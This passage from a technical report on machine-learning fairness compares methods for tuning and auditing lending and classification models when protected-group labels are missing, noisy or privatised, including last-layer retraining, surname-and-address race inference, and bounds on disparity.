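Without validation labels, the methods lost between 14 and 53 points. Tuning for the average usually selected longer training and weaker regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely). All six label-free results are below those for standard training, which were 72.6% and 47.2%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Liu and colleagues tuned standard training with group labels too. But Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% and 46.9% from standard training without group labels, so a developer who could only tune for the average would probably have done better with standard training than with any of the three methods.

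Tuning with group labels can help as much as the debiasing method itself. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) cite another team's results for standard training tuned with group labels, which scored 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. These scores are close to those of Just Train Twice.

The dependence on labels is widespread and easy to miss. Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, call their method "group annotation-agnostic", but when the training data have no group labels, they use a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training the first model. Roburin and colleagues found a less visible case in George and EIIL, two methods that infer groups. Both used settings from the original study of group DRO, whose researchers had chosen them using true group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware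 Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, even those that otherwise use no labels. The comparison is fair, but its results reflect how the methods perform for a developer who has group labels.

### Substitutes for validation labels

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the outcome the model predicts least well. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark of methods for neglected groups, uses it when the validation set has no group labels. It helps when the neglected group has a rare outcome, as blond men do in CelebA. It would not help the lender in the earlier example, which correctly judges 75% of the applicants who would repay and 75% of those who would default. The lender's worst-class accuracy is 75%, although it is right about only 60% of the group B applicants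 who would repay.

A developer can also tune on inferred groups. Roburin and colleagues do so for images:

1. Train a network briefly on the task, so that it picks up the easy clues.
2. For each image, compute a Gram matrix from the network's features. The matrix records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, which captures texture and colour better than layout.
3. Sort the training images into clusters with similar matrices, and combine each cluster with each outcome to form the inferred groups.
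4. Train the final model with group DRO on these groups.
5. Assign the validation images to the same clusters, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst inferred group.

Tsirigotis and colleagues use a deliberately biased model in place of clusters. Their method, uLA, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the images alone, for example to recognise altered copies of the same photograph.
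2. Freeze that network and train a simple classifier on its features to predict the outcome. The classifier tends to rely on the misleading clue.
3. Train the final model with the biased model's prediction as a head start. Suppose that 95% of the people whom the biased model calls "not blond" are in fact not blond. For these people, training adds log 0.95 = −0.05 to the score for "not blond" and log 0.05 = −3.0 to the score for "blond". The final model then only has to learn what the biased model misses. At prediction time the developer leaves the adjustment out.
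4. Sort the validation examples by true outcome and biased prediction. With two outcomes this gives four cells. Choose the settings and stopping point with the highest accuracy in the worst cell, or the highest average across cells if there are many outcomes.

On CelebA, blond people whom the biased model classifies as "not blond" are used as a substitute for blond men. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of methods tuned with these substitutes and methods tuned with true labels. LC is an earlier method that also adjusts scores with a biased model.

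| | Settings chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Gram-matrix clustering | Inferred groups | 85.3% | 80.3% |
| Gram-matrix clustering | True labels | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| uLA | Biased model's predictions | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Just Train Twice | True labels | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| LC | True labels | 90.5% | 88.1% |

Both substitutes recover most of what Just Train Twice loses without labels. The CelebA figures don't show that inferred groups are better than true ones for tuning, because the settings in the "true labels" row for Gram-matrix clustering came from the earlier study of group DRO and nobody had tuned them for this method. Labels also influenced the method's design. Roburin and colleagues compared network layers by how well the resulting clusters matched the true backgrounds in Waterbirds, and used the best one, whose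 clusters matched 93% of images. With features from a different network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 53.7%, and a developer without labels would not have known which features to pick.

Tsirigotis and colleagues checked whether their criterion ranks models correctly by correlating it with test accuracy averaged over the true groups. On a dataset of everyday objects with artificial distortions, the correlation was 0.82. It fell to 0.69 when they trained the whole biased network on the outcomes, because such a network can fit the training data completely. When it does, its predictions match the true outcomes, and the criterion becomes ordinary accuracy.

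Recent work extends tuning on inferred groups to tabular data, which is closer to a lender's records. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts large models pre-trained for tabular data. One version of the method chooses its clusters without group labels or validation data. In another version, worst-group validation accuracy on the Adult income data stayed between 70.37% and 70.44% across the six values tried for one important setting. A method this insensitive to the setting would suit a developer without group labels, but measuring the insensitivity required those labels.

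### When unlabelled data cannot identify the group

All these substitutes assume something about which clue is misleading. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that the data alone can't determine which one it is.

Their example works for a lender with two equally large regions and two clues to repayment, income and address. In the pooled records, income points to the right outcome 75% of the time and address 85% of the time. There are at least two possible explanations:

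- Income is right 75% of the time in both regions. Address is right 80% of the time in one region and 90% in the other, so it is the unstable clue.
- Address is right 85% of the time in both regions. Income is right 80% of the time in one region and 70% in the other, so it is the unstable clue.

The pooled records are identical in both cases, including how often both clues are right together. But in the first case the lender should worry about people with a misleading address, and in the second about people with a misleading income. If the lender had recorded the region, it could tell the cases apart. Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled data of this kind has another explanation with different stable clues.

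They also studied the problem using handwritten digits coloured red or green. Shape was the stable clue in one version and colour in the other. In the test data, the unstable clue agreed with the answer only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers groups from a first model's errors, was right 67.2% of the time when shape was stable but only 17.8% when colour was. Learning from Failure was right 21.2% of the time when shape was stable and 74.2% when colour was. A method that was given the setting each training example came from scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

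More validation data from the same pool would not help, because both explanations would fit it equally well. Tuning on the groups EIIL infers can't reveal whether those groups are wrong either, because the model that does best on them will look successful even if they are.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, a stable relationship may not hold within the inferred groups. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that recorded settings can also be insufficient if they are too similar. In the lending example, if address gave the right prediction 85% of the time in both regions, recording the region would not reveal that address might fail elsewhere.

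Other information can sometimes take the place of group labels. Lin and colleagues use variables such as time and location to infer the settings, and give conditions under which this identifies the stable clues. A lender usually knows when and where each person applied, but it would still have to argue that the clues vary across those dates and places in the way the method requires.

### Retraining only the last layer

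A developer who can get a few group labels can use them for training instead of tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend this because choosing between settings uses only part of the information in a labelled validation set.

Their method depends on a surprising property of standard training. A network trained on Waterbirds was right for 73.8% of the worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight. A network's last layer sets these weights, so the developer can correct them without retraining the rest:

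1. Train a network in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take a group-labelled set of held-out examples. Keep everyone in the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on this balanced set.
4. Repeat with different random samples, ten times in the paper, and average the resulting weights.

Last-layer retraining has only one setting to tune, the strength of regularisation. Using the same labelled validation sets that Just Train Twice uses for tuning, it had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, by 6.2 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA, 2.1 on MultiNLI and 0.8 on CivilComments. It also worked when the original network performed poorly, raising the worst-group accuracy of one Waterbirds network from 24.1% to 88.0%.

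The balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, but the researchers needed labels for all 1,199 validation images to assemble it. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, tested how far the number of labels can fall. They used half the labelled examples to retrain the last layer with group DRO and the other half to choose settings. They compared this with Just Train Twice and with SSA, which trains a model on the labelled examples to guess everyone else's group. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

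| Group-labelled examples | Just Train Twice | SSA | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, about 4,000 | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, about 2,000 | 81.1% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| CelebA, about 1,000 | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| Waterbirds, about 240 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds, about 120 | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Waterbirds, about 60 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |

The figure of 60 labels for Waterbirds is a special case, because half of each kind of bird in its validation set appears on the unusual background. Sixty of those images therefore include about seven waterbirds on land. That group makes up 1.2% of the training data, so 60 random training images would contain fewer than one on average. The CelebA figures, where about 1,000 labels included roughly nine blond men, are a better guide for most organisations.

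The worst group has so few members that one changed prediction moves its measured accuracy by 11 points. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning for many groups at once, therefore advises tuning for the worst group only when there is enough validation data. With little data, choosing settings by overall loss was often more reliable. Last-layer retraining is less affected because it has little to tune.

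### Last-layer retraining without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that balancing the outcomes instead of the groups gives much of the benefit. The developer needs to know only who repaid and who defaulted. Worst-group accuracy was:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
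| Standard training, balanced outcomes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced outcomes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

These CivilComments figures use four broad groups, so they are not comparable with the ones for Just Train Twice. The Waterbirds result again benefits from the unusual validation set. A second experiment avoids this by using only training data. LaBonte and colleagues trained on a random 95% of the data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced outcomes and no tuning. This did better than training on all the data for three of the datasets, by up to 17 points, but worse for MultiNLI. They can't fully explain the gain, since both parts of the data underrepresent the same groups. They suggest using the split only if standard training performs about as well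 on 95% of the data as on all of it.

### Choosing between no labels and a few

A developer who cannot get any labels should prefer methods with little to tune. For a neural network, the 95/5 split is a sensible first attempt. Tuning on inferred groups makes sense if the developer has outside reason to believe that those groups correspond to the protected attribute. Tuning Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or CVaR for average accuracy is hard to justify on the evidence above.

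If a developer can label a small set of examples, last-layer retraining is usually the better use of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting examples by outcome before labelling them, to find more of the smallest group. In CelebA's validation set, blond men appear in one of every 109 photographs, but in one of every 17 photographs of blond people. The developer should also set aside some labelled examples for the final evaluation, because a model usually scores better on examples used to train or tune it.

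The law may determine whether a lender can retrain a model on protected-attribute labels. Even if an American car lender had race labels, retraining on them would take race into account more directly than tuning does. A European lender that wants to retrain on ethnicity labels could prepare its case under Article 4a by first trying balanced outcomes and measuring the gap that remains. A large gap would be evidence that the lender needs the labels for training as well.

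Many lenders use decision trees, which have no last layer to retrain. They could still use a small labelled set to choose between candidate models, but the set would have to include enough members of the smallest group for lenders to tell the candidates apart.

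## Measuring disparities with proxies and incomplete data

A lender that cannot obtain even a few group labels can still use public statistics to estimate its disparities. Its records contain loan decisions, surnames and addresses, and the US census publishes the racial make-up of neighbourhoods and of common surnames. Neither source links race to loan decisions, so the lender must either assume how the two are related or accept a range of possible disparities.

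### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. The CFPB used it to decide whom Ally Financial should compensate. Meta built it into a system, introduced in 2023, that adjusts who sees housing, job and credit advertisements. For each group, BISG multiplies two census figures:

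score = share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the area

It then divides each score by the total, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's area is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's group A members and 4 in 1,000 of its group B members.

- A: 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006
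- B: 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016

The probability that the applicant belongs to B is 0.0016 / 0.0022, or 73%, although the surname alone made A more likely. The multiplication is valid only if, within each group, people with different surnames are spread across areas in the same way. This condition fails where families from one region share surnames and settle near one another.

For many people, surname and postcode don't clearly indicate race. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a borrower named Jones in one San Francisco postcode, who has a 47% chance of being White and a 31% chance of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

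The error rates can be high. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, where the electoral register records race. They assigned a person to a group if the estimated probability of belonging to it exceeded 50%. Of the people they classified as Black, 47% were White and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those they classified as White, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of White people among those classified as Black from 47% to 38%, but a higher cut-off also leaves more people unclassified.

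### Likeliest group or weighted average

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways an auditor can estimate the gap between groups from these probabilities. Thresholding assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, leaves out everyone else and compares the groups' approval rates. Weighting counts each person partly in every group, so the applicant above counts as 0.73 of a B member and 0.27 of an A member.

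The lender from the earlier examples has 100 applicants from each group. Postcode 1 is 80% A and has an approval rate of 70%, and postcode 2 is 20% A and has an approval rate of 40%. With postcode as the only proxy, thresholding treats everyone in postcode 1 as A and everyone in postcode 2 as B, so it gives a gap of 30 points. Weighting gives approval rates of 64% and 46%, a gap of 18 points. That is correct if the lender treats the two groups alike within each postcode. But the same postcode totals are also consistent with other patterns:

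| Approval within each postcode | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for A and B | 18 points | 30 | 18 |
| A's rate 25 points higher | 34 points | 30 | 18 |
| B's rate 12.5 points higher | 10 points | 30 | 18 |

Both methods understate the gap in the second row and overstate it in the third, and the lender's records are identical in all three.

Chen and colleagues derive the error of each method, assuming that the probabilities themselves are correct. For weighting with two groups, their result comes to

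weighted gap = true gap − (average over applicants of *a* × *b* × local gap) / (*A* × *B*)

where *a* and *b* are the two groups' shares of the applicant's area, *A* and *B* are their shares of all applicants, and the local gap is A's approval rate in the area minus B's. In the second row of the table, *a* × *b* × local gap is 0.8 × 0.2 × 25 = 4 points in both postcodes. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives 16 points, the difference between 34 and 18.

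Thresholding has a second source of error, the differences between areas. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood that is 70% A and nobody in a poor neighbourhood that is 30% A. The true gap is 40 points. Thresholding gives 100, because it counts the successful B applicants as A and the unsuccessful A applicants as B. In another example the lender favours B slightly within each neighbourhood, and thresholding turns a true gap of 10 points into 46. (Weighting would give 18.)

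The researchers then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include self-reported race, to measure the errors in practice. Their only proxy was the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, generally by more at higher cut-offs. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

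Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who were still classified lived in the most segregated tracts, where approval rates for these groups were lower than elsewhere. A low cut-off gave smaller errors in this dataset, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

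Weighting is usually the better choice. It has one source of error, and the lender may know whether that error overstates or understates the gap. If the lender has reason to think that its staff favour A over B among people from the same area, the true gap is at least as large as the weighted one. Weighting can be exact for an automated decision if the group probabilities account for every input the model uses, because people with the same inputs then get the same decision. A census table of surnames and addresses doesn't provide such probabilities for a model that also uses income and credit history.

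### The range of gaps that the data allow

Kallus and colleagues calculate every gap consistent with the data rather than a single figure. They prove that the true gap cannot be determined without further assumptions, unless the proxy reveals either the group or the decision with certainty. Data on more applicants would not help, because the missing information is how group and decision are related within each area.

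The limits in any one area follow from counting. Take an area with 100 applicants, of whom 90 belong to A, and suppose that the lender approves 40. At most, all 40 approvals went to A, which gives A a rate of 40/90 = 44.4%. At least 30 of them must have gone to A, because only 10 applicants belong to B, and that gives 30/90 = 33.3%. A's approval rate in this area therefore lies between 33.3% and 44.4%. Where half the applicants belong to A and the lender approves half, all the approvals could have gone to A or none of them, so A's rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. In general, among 100 applicants,

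- most approvals for A = the smaller of (approvals) and (A applicants)
- fewest approvals for A = approvals + A applicants − 100, or zero if that is negative

Adding up the areas gives the range for the whole lender. A received between 50 and 70 of the 70 approvals in postcode 1, and between 0 and 20 of the 40 in postcode 2. A's overall approval rate is therefore between 50% and 90%, and B's falls from 60% to 20% as A's rises, so the gap could be anything from −10 to +70 points. All three true gaps in the table fall inside this range. Because the range includes zero, the lender cannot be sure which group it favours.

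The width of the range depends on the proxy. Kallus and colleagues tested the method on mortgage applications using county and income, and the ranges were large even though county was more informative than income. In a second study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race very well and the ranges were small. A wide range is still a useful warning against trusting any single estimate. A range that excludes zero shows a disparity without requiring any assumption about how the lender treats people within an area.

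Calculating the limits requires accurate group shares for the lender's applicants, who are not a random sample of residents. If half an area's residents belong to A but A members are twice as likely to apply, two-thirds of the applicants belong to A. Limits calculated from the census share would then be wrong, and the lender could not detect the error from its own records.

### Narrower bounds from a small labelled sample

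A few group labels can narrow the range considerably. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2024) combines the weighted gap with a second estimate, which comes from a regression line relating the approval rate to the estimated probability of belonging to A. For the lender, the approval rate rises by 30 points as that probability goes from 20% to 80%, equivalent to 50 points from 0% to 100%.

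They prove that the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate, here between 18 and 50 points, if two conditions hold on average:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, A members have a higher approval rate than B members.
- Within each group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to A have a higher approval rate.

If both relationships are reversed, the two estimates swap as upper and lower limits. The lender needs the labelled sample to check whether the conditions hold. In the second row of the table both hold, and the true gap of 34 points is inside the range. In the third row B has the higher rate within each postcode, so the first condition fails and the true gap of 10 points is outside the range.

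Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter records that include self-reported race, from six southern US states. In each state they trained a model to predict who voted in 2016, estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, and measured the gaps between Black and other voters among 150,000 people. They used true race for only 1,500 people (1%). Their bounds were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues, and up to 5.5 times. The older bounds consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points, while the new ones almost always showed which group had the higher rate. On the much smaller COMPAS dataset, with race labels for half of the 1,226 people tested, the new bounds were 1.7 times narrower on average.

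Part of this improvement comes from having the labels, since the method of Kallus and colleagues works without any records that contain both a person's race and the decision. A lender with 1,500 labels could compare the groups in that sample directly. If 300 people belonged to the smaller group and the rates were near 50%, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The combined method is worth the extra work mainly when the sample is too small for a direct comparison, or when the lender wants to check the direct estimate against the full records. Both uses require a sample that represents all applicants, which a voluntary survey may not provide.

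### Two datasets that share one variable

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of bounds to a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The bank's data show how savings relate to occupation among its customers, and the census shows how occupation relates to ethnicity, but neither source shows how savings differ between ethnic groups in the same occupation. The researchers generate many joint distributions (complete tables of savings, occupation and ethnicity) that agree with both sources, run the model on each and record the gap between ethnic groups.

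They tested this in 25,000 simulated cases, using 1,000 random populations with 25 pairs of datasets for each. One pair matched the population exactly, and they distorted the other 24 to imitate sources that disagree. Each variable had only two values. The range of possible gaps always contained the true demographic parity gap, but it was 57 points wide on average.

Ramineni and colleagues also suggest estimating the gap by averaging the possible gaps. In simulations, this estimate was 0.2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The simulated populations were random, with no tendency to favour either group, so overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. But a real lender has only one gap to estimate and could easily be 15 points off.

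The bounds were more useful on the Adult income data. The researchers calculated bounds on the ratio of the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions, and every value consistent with the two datasets was below 0.8. An auditor could conclude that the model fails the four-fifths rule without seeing sex and the model's inputs together.

They also tried a shortcut that assumes the bank's other variables are unrelated to the protected attribute among people with the same occupation, much like the assumption that makes weighting exact. The ratio was off by 0.047 on Adult and by less than 0.001 on COMPAS. A second shortcut, which assumes that a hidden variable explains all the relationships in the data, was off by 0.162 on Adult. An auditor with no labels could not tell in advance which shortcut would work. The bounds avoid these assumptions, but the computation grows exponentially with the number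 of variables, and the researchers tested the bounds with only three.

### Inferred race in audits of advertising

Imana and colleagues study an auditor who has even less information and buys ads on a social media platform to test whether its algorithm favours one race. The auditor runs two ads for the same audience at the same time and compares the racial mix of the people who see them. Competition from other advertisers and differences in who is online affect both ads equally, so a difference in racial mix suggests that the algorithm is the cause.

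Earlier audits used voter files to build audiences that were half Black and half White, but only a few US states record race in these files. Elsewhere, the auditor has to infer it. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor cannot weight individual viewers by their inferred probabilities of being Black or White and has to use thresholding.

Suppose the auditor selects 5,000 people classified as Black and 5,000 classified as White. The platform shows the first ad to 5.2% of Black users and 7.8% of White users, and the second ad to 6.5% of both. If every classification were correct, Black users would make up 40% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the second's, a difference of 10 points. Now suppose, roughly as in North Carolina, that half of the people classified as Black are White and 15% of those classified as White are Black. People classified as Black then make up 46.7% of the first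 ad's viewers, and the difference shrinks to 3.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that uses the known error rates to work backwards from the platform's totals. It estimates how strongly the algorithm favours one group, then how many Black and White people saw each ad. In this example, the correction raises the difference to about 8 points, which is significant under their test.

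The simulations covered a range of audience sizes, error rates and degrees of favouritism. With an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected audit missed cases in which the platform showed the ad between 8% and 26% less often to Black users. An audit with true race would have detected these cases, and the corrected audit did detect them. The uncorrected audit missed a narrower range of cases with audiences of 30,000 and 60,000, and with higher BISG cut-offs.

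The correction may also cause false alarms. It enlarges chance differences along with real ones, and the significance test treats the corrected numbers as if the platform had counted them directly. By a rough calculation with the figures above, an algorithm that favours no one would fail the test about 20–25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the expected error and leave its variability to future work.

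Imana and colleagues prove that inference errors can only hide this kind of favouritism, whereas Chen and colleagues found that thresholding usually exaggerated gaps in mortgage lending. The results differ because Imana and colleagues assume that the algorithm responds to users' true race, so misclassified people dilute the measured difference. In lending, approval also depends on factors such as income, which vary by neighbourhood, as do BISG's errors. If an ad algorithm relied heavily on location, an audit based on BISG could exaggerate its favouritism too. Imana and colleagues cite research by Rieke and others on Uber users, in which inferred race could overstate or understate a disparity but still helped find its direction.

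### Debiasing a model on noisy groups

An organisation may also use inferred groups to train the model. The group labels could come from BISG, clustering or a survey with wrong answers, or the organisation could have deliberately added errors to protect privacy. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) ask how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it is perfectly fair to the groups defined by the noisy labels.

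They prove that each true group's rate can miss its target by at most the share of that group's members with a wrong label, provided the errors don't change the group's overall size. If 20% of a group have the wrong label, its approval rate can be up to 20 points from the target. The lender can reach this limit if it uses postcode as a substitute for group and approves 55% of applicants in each postcode. If it approves as many A applicants as it can in each, 55 of the 80 A members in postcode 1 get loans, as do all 20 in postcode 2. A's approval rate is then 75% and B's is 35%, a gap of 40 points even though the two postcodes have equal rates.

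Wang and colleagues offer two remedies. The first uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to make the model satisfy the fairness rule for every set of people that could be the true group, given the largest plausible error rate. The second, soft assignment, uses the bounds of Kallus and colleagues to determine the possible group probabilities and trains the model to be fair under the worst of them. Soft assignment needs a small dataset with both the noisy and the true labels, but it leaves less uncertainty to account for.

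They tested both on the Adult data, with three racial groups, and on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, grouped by three levels of education. They randomly gave 10% to 50% of people a wrong group label. As these errors increased, a model trained directly on the noisy groups became less fair to the true groups. Both remedies satisfied the fairness rules on average at every level of error, but the models made more mistakes, especially with DRO. This loss of accuracy came from not knowing the groups, because applying the fairness rules with the true labels barely changed the error rate. It was 14.6% on Adult, compared with 14.5% for a model with no fairness rule, and 18.0% on the credit data either way.

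Random errors are also an easy test, because the mistakes of a real proxy, such as a postcode, depend on where people live and therefore on their income and credit history.

Elzayn and colleagues later compared soft assignment with their own training method, which limits the regression estimate of the gap and uses the small labelled sample to enforce the conditions that make this estimate an upper bound on the true gap. They used data on 150,000 Florida voters, with true race known for 1,500, and set various targets for the gap. On new data, their method met the target in all 12 experiments, Wang and colleagues' method met it in one, and training on the 1,500 labelled people alone never met it. The code for Wang and colleagues' method did not cover the demographic parity gap, one of the three measures. On COMPAS, with labels for about a tenth of the people, Elzayn and colleagues' method met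 the target in 34 of 36 experiments. Its accuracy was often similar to that of the other methods, but sometimes lower.

The improvement again depends on some true labels. Imana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, in which ranking algorithms that relied on inferred race produced unfair rankings unless the inferences were highly accurate. They also note that Meta has not made clear whether its ad system, which uses BISG with a cut-off of 50%, allows for errors.

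An organisation that has only a proxy should therefore be more cautious about training on it than about measuring with it. A lender that measures with a poor proxy gets an uncertain estimate, but can report the uncertainty. If it trains on the same proxy, it may change its decisions without helping the intended group, and the gap will then appear to have closed when measured with that proxy. As Chen and colleagues note, American lenders also face a legal obstacle, because fair-lending law bars them from using inferred race in credit decisions.

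### Objections to inferring race or religion

Critics most often object to proxies' error rates. Republican staff of a US congressional committee described the CFPB's use of BISG in car lending as "junk science" in the title of a 2015 report. Chen and colleagues say they do not mean to criticise proxies in general, but their results support part of the complaint, since a single disparity estimate based on thresholded proxies can be badly wrong and depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Auditors can address this by publishing bounds, or a weighted estimate with the likely direction of its error. This is enough for measuring a disparity, but not for compensation, because someone has to decide which individuals to pay.

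Self-reported labels contain errors too. Wang and colleagues point out that people may hide their religion or sexual orientation in a survey because they fear discrimination, or may give the answer that seems most acceptable. Inference is rarely more accurate than asking, but inferred labels should be compared with the answers an organisation would actually get.

Another objection is that a surname and an address may not measure the attribute an auditor wants to study. A surname common among Muslims reflects family background, and a person who has it may not be religious. The US census does not ask about religion, so an American auditor inferring religion would also lack official tables like those BISG uses for race. Wang and colleagues repeat the broader criticism that recording race as a column in a dataset treats it as a personal trait, when institutions and social relations produce it.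 They add that a model can be fair to each group separately and still treat people who belong to several groups, such as Black women, badly.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on how the discrimination works. If people refuse someone because of a name or a photograph, the relevant fact is what they perceived. Airbnb's researchers measure discrimination against its guests using race as other people perceive it from names and photographs. By contrast, a rota that conflicts with religious observance harms people who actually practise the religion, and names don't reliably identify them.

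Consent is harder to deal with, because inferring race overrides the choice of people who left the question blank. Supporters reply that the audit produces only totals and does not affect decisions about the people in it. Some questions also can't be answered without inference. The US tax authority doesn't record race, so researchers had to use BISG to study whether it audits Black taxpayers more often. Elzayn and colleagues accept that inference raises questions about who may use the estimates and for what, but judge that the benefit of finding and reducing unfairness outweighs the risks. That judgement is more convincing for an audit that deletes the individual estimates than for a company that keeps them in customers' files.

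In the EU, inferred ethnicity or religion is special-category data, so an auditor needs consent or another legal ground, such as Article 4a. In the United States, regulators have long inferred race to check lenders for discrimination. A lender that infers race itself may not get Regulation B's protection for self-tests, which covers only information the lender could not derive from its existing files.

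An organisation can avoid much of this by using addresses alone. It then needs only the census shares and the number of applications and approvals in each area to calculate both the weighted gap and the bounds. It doesn't assign anyone a racial or religious label, or a probability of belonging to a group. The estimate is less precise than one that also uses surnames, but adding surnames would split the table into cells that often contain only one person.

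## Using group labels while keeping them private

A proxy gives only an estimate or a range, so an organisation may still want to ask people their group, but those who fear it will use their answers against them may refuse. Several arrangements let an organisation calculate a disparity without letting its model's developers read anyone's group label. Some add random errors to the labels or the results, which reduces accuracy. Others split or encrypt the labels, which avoids those errors but makes the results harder for an outsider to check.

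### Randomised answers

Suppose a lender asks each applicant to toss two coins in private before saying which of two groups they belong to. Applicants who get two heads give the wrong answer, and everyone else tells the truth, so each answer has a 1/4 chance of being wrong. This is a form of randomised response. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), which applies the idea to insurance, traces it to a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965.

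If the groups are the same size, an applicant who answers "A" belongs to A with a probability of 75%. The lender can't be sure of anyone's group, but it can still measure the gap. Say it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The approval rates by answer are then

- "A": 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%
- "B": 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%

The wrong answers shrink the gap by a factor of 0.75 − 0.25 = 1/2, from 20 points to 10. Doubling the observed gap recovers the true one, but it also doubles the sampling error, so the lender needs about four times as many applicants for the same precision. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin of error is about 4 points with true labels and 9 points with randomised ones.

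Differential privacy is a way to measure this protection. A procedure satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the coin example, a member of A answers "A" with probability 3/4 and a member of B does so with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because people randomise their own answers before anyone collects them, this is local differential privacy. For two equal groups with the approval rates above, other values of ε give:

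| ε | Chance of a wrong answer | Observed gap (true gap 20 points) | Applicants needed, compared with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.9 points | 17 times as many |
| 1.1 | 25% | 10 points | 4 times |
| 2 | 12% | 15.2 points | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 5% | 18.1 points | 1.2 times |

The method needs more data when a group is small. If only 10% of applicants belong to B and a quarter of answers are wrong, three in four of the people who answer "B" actually belong to A. The 20-point gap then appears as about 4 points. The lender can still correct for this, but it needs roughly ten times as many applicants as it would with true labels.

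In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) give a correction that works for any number of groups of any size. The auditor uses the known error rate to estimate how many people belong to each group, then solves a set of equations for the groups' true rates. They also prove that if the model doesn't use the randomised label as an input, the gap between the reported groups is exactly zero if and only if the gap between the true groups is exactly zero. The proof concerns the whole population, so a small uncorrected gap in a sample doesn't show that the true gap is small.

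*Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that randomising the group labels in a dataset never increases the unfairness measured in it, and presents this as a way to reduce unfairness in the data. An auditor should be wary of that reduction because, in the example, the measured gap halves even though the lender's decisions stay the same.

To train a model on randomised group labels, Mozannar and colleagues divide the data in two. On one half, they train a model that does not use the group label as an input, while limiting the equalized odds gap between the reported groups. On the other half, they correct its decisions. For each combination of decision and reported group, they choose a probability of approval that should equalise the true groups' error rates. On the Adult income data, with sex as the attribute, this correction reduced discrimination at every privacy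 level they tried. It also lowered accuracy, more so when privacy was stronger.

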